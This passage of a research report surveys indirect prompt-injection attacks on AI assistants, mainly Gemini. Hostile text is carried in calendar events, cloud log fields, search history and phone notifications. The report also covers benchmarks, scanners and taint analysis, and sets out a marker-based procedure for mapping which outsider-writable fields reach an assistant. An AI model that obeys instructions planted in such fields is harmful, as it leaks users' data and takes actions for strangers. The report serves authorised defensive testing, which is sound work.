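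Miggo used the same field, the event description, against Gemini, with nearly the same kind of question as the trigger. A company that ran such a test would have learned that a model might obey instructions in an event description, but not whether Google Calendar accepts the event from a stranger, whether Gemini reads the description, or who can see an event that Gemini creates.

Newer benchmarks cover other kinds of data. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest of those in this report with published results, tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer. It combines 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a system, with 56 attacks. It plants attack text in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and command output, and labels everything the agent reads by source. Some text is there from the start, and some appears only when the agent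 runs a program.

Across 19 models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. A judge model decided whether each attack had succeeded by reading a record of the run. Unlike the phrase search in PyRIT's example, its rules did not count a run as a success when the agent only noticed, quoted or thought about the attack text. Fixed checks of what had changed on the computer gave a lower average of 15.4%.

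Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on a subset of cases where attacks worked especially well. Classifiers designed to check chat messages reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%, while extra warnings in the prompt reduced it to 14.3%. The warnings also made some models worse at their legitimate tasks.

LogJack covers five kinds of cloud log, including build output. Shah stored the test text as real cloud resources, which is more realistic than pasting it into a prompt, but wrote the entries and put them there directly. LogJack assumes that an ordinary user could get the same text into a log by causing an error, but doesn't check this by sending a request to an application. It also doesn't test a commercial log-reading assistant.

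Pasquini and colleagues' tool did send such requests, which is how they found that encoding could garble the text on its way into the records. LogJack could not have revealed this kind of problem.

*MobileWorldSafety* (2026) runs 13 real Android apps, including Mail, Calendar, Messages and Maps, on simulated phones, and adds five servers that give an agent extra tools. Before each task, the software plants attack text where the agent will come across it. Afterwards, it can inspect the phone's state to see what the agent did. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025) also tests mobile agents, and cites an earlier demonstration of an attack through malicious notifications. Researchers had therefore described attacking a phone assistant through its notifications by 2025, before SafeBreach published its account in June 2026.

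Research on agents' memory is even closer to how Gemini uses personal data. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) studies an office assistant that handles email and calendars. An incoming invitation can trigger the assistant without a request from the user, and the assistant may then store what it read as a summary, a set of facts or the exact words. Deleting the invitation would not necessarily delete the memory. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) benchmarks the stage at which an agent consolidates what it has read into memory.

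Tests of injection through search history are harder to find. Neither INFUSE nor LogJack plants text in search history, and a memory benchmark is only a partial substitute, because it can test what an agent does with a false record but not whether a web page can make a browser add one to the user's Google account.

### Obedience and arrival

Pasting calendar-like text into a prompt tests whether a model follows an instruction in that form. Sending a real invitation to a test account also shows whether the text reaches the assistant, which field it arrives in, what the product removes or changes along the way, and which tools the assistant has available when it reads the text.

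Tests that paste attack text into the prompt can make an attack look easier or harder than it is. An attack may look too easy in garak because the passage arrives as part of the user's own message. A model may follow an instruction there because it appears to come from the user, and might be less likely to follow the same words in a tool's output. An attack may look too hard because a filter may catch attack text that a user types but miss the same text in retrieved material, as happened with Bing Chat.

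An assistant's instructions and permissions also affect test results. Gemini's results in LogJack depended heavily on whether Shah told it that it could fix problems or only report them, so a tester has to find out what a product lets its assistant do. Nguyen and colleagues similarly say that their results apply to the agent software they used.

Tests of real services can check both whether injected text reaches the model and whether the model obeys it. In SpecterOps' *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow* (2026), a security tester put an instruction to repeat a made-up word into a page on Notion, an online notebook, then asked an agent a normal question that made it search Notion. The word appeared at the end of the answer, which confirmed both. Most simple instructions of this kind worked on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

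A missing word would have been harder to interpret, because the agent might not have read the page or might have read it and ignored the instruction. To tell which happened, the tester can plant a marker without an instruction and ask the assistant to quote the item. A quoted marker shows that the text reached the assistant, but the field may be in the context even if the marker is missing, since an assistant can leave out part of what it reads.

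In the SpecterOps test, the tester wrote the text directly into the Notion page, so the result does not show that a stranger could have put it there.

### One log entry, tested both ways

The attack on Gemini Cloud Assist shows how much the two tests differ. Suppose a tester wants to know whether text in the User-Agent, the line a visitor's browser sends to describe itself, could influence Gemini's summaries.

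For the obedience test, the tester writes a realistic log entry and puts a harmless instruction in its User-Agent field, such as a request to include a made-up word in the summary. A script pastes the entry into a prompt for a Gemini model and asks for a summary, perhaps a hundred times with each of several wordings. If the word appears in 40 of 100 summaries, the success rate for that wording is 40%.

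For the arrival test, the tester sets up a small public service on Google Cloud and sends it a web request with the same instruction in the User-Agent header. They check what the server recorded, press the button that explains the log entry, then start a new conversation and ask an open question about recent errors. The prompt details panel, if it is still available, shows some of what was sent to Gemini.

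| Question | Pasted log entry | Real web request |
|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger write to this field? | The tester assumes so | Yes, if the request needs no account and the text appears in the log |
| Does the text survive intact? | Yes, because the tester pasted it | The log shows any shortening or encoding |
| Which requests make Gemini read it? | Not tested | The button, the open question, both or neither |
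| Which tools could Gemini use? | Those the tester's script provides | Those the product provides, as far as its behaviour reveals them |
| What does the engineer see? | Not tested | The reply as the product displays it |
| How often does the model obey? | A rate for each wording | A rate too, but collecting it takes longer |

Google's repair disabled links but may have left Gemini's processing of log entries unchanged. If so, the obedience test would have returned about the same rate before and after the repair, and someone using it might have concluded that Google had done nothing. The arrival test would have shown that the text still reached Gemini but that an engineer could no longer click on the attacker's link.

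The obedience test would also have given a better measure of how often the attack worked, which Tenable did not report. Running it on a hundred pasted entries would have given at least a rough estimate and shown whether the punctuation that seemed to close the log entry made any difference.

### The case for scanners

All the flaws in Gemini had the same underlying cause, which is an argument for automated tools. If a model obeys an instruction buried in facts about the Eiffel Tower, an attacker could exploit that weakness through any source the model reads. A scanner can find the weakness without anyone knowing which sources those are, and developers can train against it. The argument is sound but limited, because Gemini's training against attacks in email helped much less with attacks in calendars. A model that passes a test on documents may therefore still fail on log entries.

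Scanners are also easy to rerun. A company can run NVIDIA's garak before each release, whereas Nassi, Cohen and Yair could not redo their study every time Google changed a model. Retesting matters because a new model's general ability is not a reliable guide to its resistance. In the INFUSE results, models with higher scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning were only slightly less vulnerable, with a correlation of −0.28. By default, garak also collects five replies to each prompt, so it can report a failure rate.

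SpecterOps reports that manual testing succeeded at first but was difficult to scale, because testers had to edit the page, ask the question and read the reply for each new wording.

Finally, a tool can cover a new path once someone has found it. A PyRIT component that sends invitations would let a company repeat the 2025 attacks with hundreds of wordings, and a Promptfoo user only has to name another gap in the prompt. Developers also borrow from each other's tools. Rubinlake notes that version 1.0.0 of PyRIT added attack techniques from garak. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes Google's own automated system for attacking its products. Unlike an outsider, Google can connect such a system to whatever Gemini reads.

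These are good reasons to use scanners, but the last depends on someone having found the path. Rubinlake's *Garak Valuta*, an assessment of garak, recommends running it before a release alongside tests designed for the product's field, and warns that garak's scores are not enough to decide whether a product is ready. NVIDIA compares garak to nmap, which security testers use to find the services they can reach on a network. The equivalent for prompt injection would be a program that finds which of an assistant's sources outsiders can write to. Asking the agent to list its tools is a start, but a tool name like "get events" does not show who can create an event.

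### Finding paths automatically

When testers can examine an application's code, they can use taint analysis tools to find paths from outside data to sensitive operations, such as database commands. Security researchers developed this technique long before language models. The tool marks outside data as tainted, follows it through the code, and reports a possible flaw if it reaches a sensitive operation without suitable checks along the way.

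*Comment and Control* (2026) applies this to automated workflows that call an AI agent. Its tool, JAW, treats the request to the model as the sensitive operation. JAW starts with an event that triggers the agent, runs the workflow, and tracks the fields an attacker controls as they pass from one program to the next. This shows which fields reached the model, how the software altered them and what text surrounded them, which is the information JAW needs to write an attack that fits. JAW therefore automates the test of whether an attacker's text reaches the model, and one run can answer most of the questions in the log example.

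JAW has to run the workflow with its own tracking code inside, whereas *Agent Audit* (2026) reads the agent's source code without running it. It recognises 12 ways programmers label a function as an agent tool, and checks whether outside data can get from that function to dangerous operations such as running a command. If the code appears to clean the data first, the program lowers the warning's confidence by 80% instead of dropping the warning. It also flags places where a developer inserts user input into a system prompt.

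This kind of analysis is harder when data passes through a model, which may repeat a planted address, paraphrase it or leave it out, while ordinary code copies or changes data by rules that a program can follow. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tries to predict whether attacker-controlled text in a prompt can carry over into the model's reply and from there reach a dangerous operation in the code. Human reviewers judged each case using the source code, the prompt template, the model's output, the attacker-controlled text and the location of the dangerous operation.

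An outside tester of Gemini has almost none of this. Google runs the assistant on its own servers and does not publish the code that fetches a calendar event, the template the event goes into or the full list of tools. An outsider therefore can't add the tracking code that taint analysis needs to follow an event's title from the calendar into the model's context. Google could run this analysis, and would find fields that no outsider has thought to try, provided that its engineers correctly identified which data comes from other people.

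Outside testers can sometimes see part of an injection's path. A Cloud Assist customer can read its own logs, so it can trace a web request to the log entry. Someone testing search history can check whether a search appears in their Google account. In both cases, the tester can confirm that the entry exists but has to infer its path from there to Gemini's context, mostly from Gemini's replies. Tenable learned more about the browsing tool only because Gemini's visible reasoning happened to show the form of an internal call.

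Phone apps pose a similar problem even for testers who control the phone. Android isolates apps from one another, so an outsider usually cannot tamper with what an app displays and has to use content that the app accepts from other people, such as a message. Testers therefore need to find out which apps and fields accept such content. *MobileProbe* (November 2026) describes finding them systematically across apps as an unsolved problem, and notes that existing tests relied on locations that researchers had identified by hand.

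## What the discoveries had in common and how to map a new product

Researchers have published attacks through five of the fields that carry outsiders' text into Gemini. Each attack required them to learn something specific about the product first.

| | Calendar titles | Calendar descriptions | Cloud logs | Search history | Phone notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepted | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepted | Anyone who could send the service a web request | A website the user visited | Anyone who could message the user |
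| Field | Event title | Event description | User-Agent | Search terms | Message text |
| Trigger | A question about events, usually followed by a short reply | A question about the user's schedule | The "Explain" button, or a question that led Gemini to the logs | Any message to the personalization model, even a greeting | A request to read messages, plus a reply for most actions |
| What the user could see | The title, unless it was behind "Show more" | A harmless answer and an extra event | A summary, with the planted text in a closed panel | A link in the reply and odd searches in the history | The notification, though a driver would only hear Gemini's version |
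| Exit | The reply, calendar changes, home devices, the browser, Zoom | A new calendar event | A link in the summary | A link in the reply | The reply, home devices, web addresses, Zoom, saved memories |
| Account or device needed | Web app, mobile app or Google Assistant, depending on the effect | For the attacker, an account that could see event details | A Google Cloud project with Cloud Assist | A personal account with the experimental model | An Android phone with notification access |
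| Product fact to learn | An unrelated agent would act only after the user's next message | Gemini read descriptions and could create events | Summaries used raw log entries as well as metadata | Google saved a search only if the whole tab started to load it | Gemini did not read link text aloud, but its safety check apparently counted it |

Tenable's browsing-tool attack has no column because it was a way to get data out and did not depend on one source.

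### Four discoveries in different orders

All five attacks depended on four discoveries. Researchers had to notice that a feature read raw text, find a way for an outsider to write that text, learn what form the text had to take to arrive intact, and find a way to get data out. The order varied between attacks.

For cloud logs, Tenable started with what Gemini read and then asked which parts of a log entry a stranger could supply. For search history, it first supposed that an attacker could write to the history and then had to find a way to do it. According to Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, the researchers already knew that Gemini used event details and guessed that it would follow instructions in one of them. SafeBreach wanted an entry point that was more widely available than the calendar, so it chose text messages and found a Gemini tool that read them.

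The discoveries also differed in which step was hard. Sending an invitation or a message is normal use of a calendar or phone, so the researchers needed no new technique to write to those sources. They spent most of their effort making Gemini do something harmful afterwards. Writing to someone's search history took a carefully timed script, but getting data out took only an ordinary link.

A tester who lists only what the assistant reads could therefore wrongly dismiss a source such as search history, because it seems to belong to the user. A list of only the fields outsiders can write to would be huge, and the assistant may never read most of them. Testers need both lists, and the paths worth investigating are the ones that appear on both.

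None of the researchers describes making such lists for the whole of Gemini. They followed up particular ideas, and the published accounts report no tests of some others. Tenable warns that the metadata of cloud resources could carry instructions just as logs did, but reports no test. Nassi and colleagues suggest, but did not try, an attack in which someone creates a fake restaurant on Google Maps with attack text in its name and waits for people to ask Gemini where to eat nearby. The attacker would not need anyone's email address or phone number.

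### Why knowledge of the product was needed

Google's documentation often names a source without naming the fields that Gemini reads. When Google (2025) made its Workspace connections generally available in the Gemini app, it listed Calendar, Docs, Drive, Gmail, Keep and Tasks. On a later help page, Google explains that Gemini cannot access comments or images in Docs or Gmail, but it does not list the parts of a calendar event. Someone could learn from these pages that Gemini read the calendar, but not that it read event descriptions.

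Documentation can also omit a whole source. An early, undated version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist overview* has a table of supported data sources that lists programming interfaces for cloud assets, performance measurements and recommendations, but no logs. The page may be older than the log summaries, or Google may have treated those as a separate feature. Either way, a tester who took the table as complete would have missed logs, the source that Tenable used.

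Google did document the log summaries elsewhere, but even Google Cloud's *Logeinträge mit Gemini-Unterstützung zusammenfassen*, the German version of that documentation from September 2025, does not mention that a stranger may have written part of a log entry. This version also dates from after the fix, so it does not show what a tester could have read in 2024.

Fields within one source can also differ in whether a stranger can write them and whether Gemini can read them. In a log entry, a stranger can write the User-Agent but not the status code. In Google Docs, Gemini can read the body of a document but not the comments. Testing one field is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same item.

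The same account can give different results on different devices. Google says the available connections vary by app, device and country, among other things. They also depend on the Keep Activity setting. Turning it off disconnects all of these apps from Gemini on the web, iPhones and smart watches, but on Android the Utilities, Phone, Messages and WhatsApp connections keep working. A tester who turned it off to keep experiments out of the account's history would disconnect the calendar, but could still ask Gemini to read notifications on an Android phone.

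Testing the web and phone apps may not be enough either. Gemini can also use these connections in a side panel in the Chrome browser and in Gemini Spark, Google's autonomous agent, according to Zapier's *Gemini connected apps*.

Finally, another product often sets the rules for who can write to a source, so examining Gemini alone would not reveal them. WhatsApp's rules determine who can message a user, a company's web server determines what goes into its logs, and Maps' rules determine who can name a restaurant there. Gemini automatically uses public information from Maps, Search, Flights, Hotels and YouTube, and Google says the settings for connected apps do not change this.

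An attacker can sometimes do without this knowledge by putting text everywhere, as Pasquini and colleagues' tool did. This works when sending text takes little effort and a crude attempt reaches the model intact. It would have been less effective against Gemini's search history, because a crude attempt would not have got through.

### What a published list would change

Google could remove some of these obstacles by publishing, for each app, every field that Gemini reads, the requests that make it read them, and the tools it can use afterwards. Testers would then know which apps to test, and would no longer need to find out by experiment that log summaries include raw entries, that Gemini reads event descriptions, or that the Android app has a tool for notifications.

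Such a list would not show who can write to each field, since that depends on other products and on users' settings. It would probably also omit details such as the longest search Gemini will process, or the difference between what Gemini displays and what it reads aloud. Researchers could still have much work to do even when the vendor has announced a source, as Tenable did with search history.

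A complete list would save defenders more time than it would save attackers, who could also read it. Defenders have to check every path, while attackers need only one that works and can already look for it by experimenting on their own accounts.

Some vendors already point their customers to part of this information. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* tells administrators to review the actions and OAuth scopes approved for their organisation. An OAuth scope is a permission that lets one app use another, for example to read a user's calendar. Scopes are a good starting point for listing sources, but an administrator can't tell from a permission to read calendar events which parts of an event the software passes to the model.

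### A procedure for mapping an assistant

Testers can look for these paths without attacking anyone. They need permission from whoever runs the product and at least two accounts of their own, one to act as the assistant's user and one to act as the outsider. Google warns researchers that it cannot authorise tests of Google-branded websites run by its partners. A tester may send a harmless WhatsApp message to their own phone, but permission to test Gemini does not cover tampering with WhatsApp.

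The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the sources the assistant might read, using its permissions, documentation and behaviour.
2. List the fields in each source and who can write to each one.
3. Plant a different harmless marker in every field.
4. Ask ordinary questions in each version of the assistant.
5. Record which markers surface.
6. Rank the paths by who can write to them and which tools the assistant can use.
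7. Repeat the test when the product changes.

Permissions help with the first step because they show what the assistant could read, even if the documentation doesn't. An Android phone's settings, for example, include a switch for Google's access to notifications. Cloud Assist's permissions are less informative because they are the same as those of the person asking, according to Google Cloud's *IAM requirements for using Gemini Cloud Assist*. An administrator's list of possible sources could therefore include nearly everything the company runs. The roles that Google Cloud recommends for particular jobs narrow the list. Those for troubleshooting a network include permission to view logs, measurements and traces.

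Example requests in the documentation often reveal more than descriptions of a feature. For instance, "Play my WhatsApp messages", from Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, shows that text from another company's app can reach Gemini. A tester can also ask the assistant what it reads, but should verify the answer, since Google warns that Cloud Assist can produce plausible but false statements.

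For the second step, it helps to sort possible writers into four groups: anyone at all, anyone who knows the user's address or number, people the user already deals with, and only the user. Testers should confirm the group by trying to write from the outsider's account.

#### Choosing and planting markers

A marker should be easy to recognise and relevant enough for the model to mention. An invented name that fits the field works better than a random string such as "QX7-41", which is unique but may be left out of a meeting summary as clutter. The tester might call a meeting "Tarnwick budget review", say in its description that it concerns the Oslemere contract, and set its location as the Pellgrove room. If the reply mentions Oslemere, the assistant has read the description.

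Before questioning the assistant, the tester should check that each marker arrived intact in its source, for example by opening the event or log entry. If a marker never arrived, its absence from the reply is not evidence that the assistant doesn't read that source.

The tester must never type a marker into the conversation, because the assistant could simply repeat it. Each check needs a new conversation, with memory and past chats switched off if possible, because the assistant might otherwise recall a marker from an earlier test.

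Markers can also reach Gemini by a second route. "Tarnwick" might come from the invitation email instead of the calendar, so the tester should delete that email first. Checking the sources that Google says Gemini lists after its response also helps.

#### Asking and recording

The questions should resemble what people ask in normal use, since the test is meant to show what that use brings into the context. They also have to make the assistant check the right source. Google advises users to name the service or type of content, such as "email" or "calendar", in the first request of each conversation. A tester who only asked "Am I busy tomorrow?" might get an answer without Gemini reading the calendar.

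For each check, the tester records the exact request, the app and device, the relevant settings, the date, and the full reply. A voice assistant's full reply includes both what it said and what it displayed.

Once a marker has appeared, the tester can replace it with a harmless instruction to see whether the assistant follows instructions in that field.

#### Ranking the paths

Nassi and colleagues' attack impact scores can help with the ranking. On their privacy scale, stealing a user's calendar events is severe, while stealing email or passwords or filming the user is critical. On their financial scale, a loss below $100 is minor and one above $10,000 is critical. The tester scores each path by the worst thing the assistant could do with the tools available when it reads the field.

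Their likelihood score doesn't consider whether an outsider's text will reach the source, so a reviewer can use the four groups of writers instead. A field that strangers can write to, in an app that can send email, should then rank above a field that only colleagues can write to, in an app that can only answer questions.

### Why the map goes out of date

A map describes the product only as it was on the day of the test. An older copy of the Utilities page, from when Google still called these connections "extensions", covers alarms, apps, device settings and media, but does not mention notifications. The newer copy adds reading and replying to messages. The agent therefore gained a source of input that a map of the older version would not include, and every messaging app on the phone became a possible way to send text to it.

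Cloud Assist has changed even more. According to Google Cloud's newer overview, its context includes all visible text on the console page the user is viewing. Anything an outsider can get displayed on such a page might now reach the model, so there are many more fields to test. The overview also lists memory that carries details across a session, and connections to Slack, WhatsApp and ServiceNow, a system companies use to track support requests.

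Some of Cloud Assist's new features start without anyone asking a question. A company can set an alert to make it investigate a problem in the background, and unusual costs can trigger an analysis once a day. An outsider might be able to start such an investigation by causing errors, as in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues. Only asking Cloud Assist questions would not test this, so the tester would have to plant the markers, set off an alert and read the report.

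When Cloud Assist acts on its own in the background, it uses a dedicated service account, which is an identity for software, instead of an employee's credentials. The company can give this account less access than an administrator has, which limits the damage a planted instruction could do. Because the permissions differ, the results of a test in the chat panel do not carry over to the background agent.

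Testers should therefore repeat the procedure when a vendor adds a connection, a tool or a new way to start the assistant. A new model is also a reason to repeat it, because the model may search the same sources differently.

### When a marker does not surface

A marker may be missing from a reply only because it was irrelevant to the question. Someone who asks about the day's meetings wants times and titles, so a good reply may omit every description.

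Summaries make this more likely. Google says the Gemini mobile app summarises long messages, and that users can ask it to read them in full. A marker at the end of a long message might therefore appear only after a request like "Read all my messages in full." For other sources, the tester can ask a question that the marker answers. For example, if an event's description says to bring the Oslemere folder, the tester can ask what to bring. A correct answer shows the assistant can read the field, though it may not load the field for every question.

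A marker can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the field:

- A setting has disconnected the source, or the vendor has not yet released the feature to that account.
- The assistant retrieved an older item. Google warns that Gemini sometimes uses an outdated email when a newer one exists.
- The source has changed too recently for the assistant to have the new text.
- The assistant displayed the marker but did not say it aloud, as could happen with the text of a link.

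Control markers help detect the first three problems. The tester puts one in a field the assistant is known to read, such as the title of the same event. If neither marker appears, the assistant probably did not retrieve the event, and the check should count as inconclusive.

Repeating the question also helps. If the assistant mentions a field in a fraction *p* of its replies, and the replies are independent, the chance of missing it in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a field that surfaces 30% of the time, a single question misses it with probability 0.7. Five questions miss it with probability

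0.7^5 ≈ 0.17,

and nine with probability

0.7^9 ≈ 0.04.

Replies to identical questions are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real chance of missing the field may be higher. Varying the wording reduces this problem. Repeating the question won't reveal a field that the assistant reads but never mentions.

For such a field, the tester can compare two accounts that are identical except for the text in that field. A consistent difference between the assistant's answers for the two accounts would suggest that it read the field. A model's answers also vary by chance, so this test takes many more conversations and makes sense only for the most dangerous paths.

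### An example with 144 checks

Consider an invented office assistant with a web app and a phone app. Its tester has listed six sources and four fields in each:

| Source | Fields |
|---|---|
| Documents | Main text, title, comments, author's name |
| Web pages | Main text, title, image descriptions, address |
| Email | Subject, body, sender's name, attachment name |
| Calendar | Title, description, location, organiser's name |
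| Phone notifications | Message text, sender's name, group name, app's name |
| Contacts | Name, employer, job title, notes |

The tester wants to try three kinds of request: a general summary, a question about one item, and a request to do something with an item, such as replying to it. Every combination of field, request and app is one check, which gives

6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144.

A test that used only the main text of documents and web pages would cover two fields:

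2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

The test covers 12/144 of the map, or about 8%. It may cover a larger share of the risk, since documents and web pages may carry more real attacks than the other sources. But a test limited to the main text of documents and web pages would have missed all five fields used in the published attacks on Gemini.

The true coverage could be lower than 8% because the tester can only count known sources. If the assistant also reads a seventh source with four fields, there are 168 checks and the 12 cover about 7% of them.

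The work is less daunting than 144 suggests. Because each field has its own marker, one conversation about a calendar event can test all four of its fields together. The tester needs one conversation for each combination of source, request and app, or

6 × 3 × 2 = 36.

One person could do this in a day or two. Some fields appear in only 30% of replies, and holding each conversation nine times to catch them would bring the total to 324. Ranking helps the tester decide which conversations to repeat.

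Suppose that only the user can edit contacts and only an app's developer can choose the app's name. The web app cannot read notifications. The phone app can send messages and control devices, whereas the web app can only answer questions and draft text. The company's settings also keep out documents and calendar invitations from strangers. The tester then narrows the list like this:

| Rule | Checks left | Conversations left |
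|---|---|---|
| Start with every combination | 144 | 36 |
| Keep fields that outsiders can write to | 114 | 30 |
| Keep sources that the app can read | 105 | 27 |
| Keep the app that can send messages and control devices | 57 | 15 |
| Keep sources that strangers can write to | 33 | 9 |

The nine remaining conversations cover web pages, email and notifications on the phone. The tester holds all 36 conversations once and these nine another eight times each:

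36 + (9 × 8) = 108.

Repeating only part takes a third of the 324 conversations needed to repeat everything, but still covers 11 fields, including subject lines, sender names and attachment names.

### What the ranking can miss

The last rule removes the calendar from the repeated tests, even though two of the five published attacks on Gemini began there. Excluding strangers still leaves colleagues, and a colleague was the most likely attacker in Miggo's case. A company worried about its own employees, or about an intruder using an employee's account, should rank shared calendars much higher.

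The rule about tools excludes the web app, where the 2025 researchers made Gemini delete calendar events. Ranking the most dramatic effects highest can also undervalue assistants that only give answers, since false answers can do harm.

A mistake under the first rule is the hardest to notice. In the example, the tester drops contacts because only the user can edit them. But if the phone automatically saved message senders' names, a stranger could put text in a contact's name. The assumption that only the user can edit a field would also have excluded search history from a test of Gemini. Before dropping a field, the tester should check whether imports, automatic saving or links from other websites could put text there.

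The single complete pass provides some protection against these mistakes. It includes each calendar field in six conversations, one for each combination of request and app. If a field surfaced 30% of the time in all of them, the chance of missing it would be

0.7^6 ≈ 0.12.

But if the assistant read the field in response to only one kind of request in one app, the pass would include just one useful conversation and miss the field 70% of the time. The tester can reduce these misses by repeating a few randomly chosen low-ranked conversations in each round. Over several rounds, even fields that looked unimportant would have more than one chance of being found.
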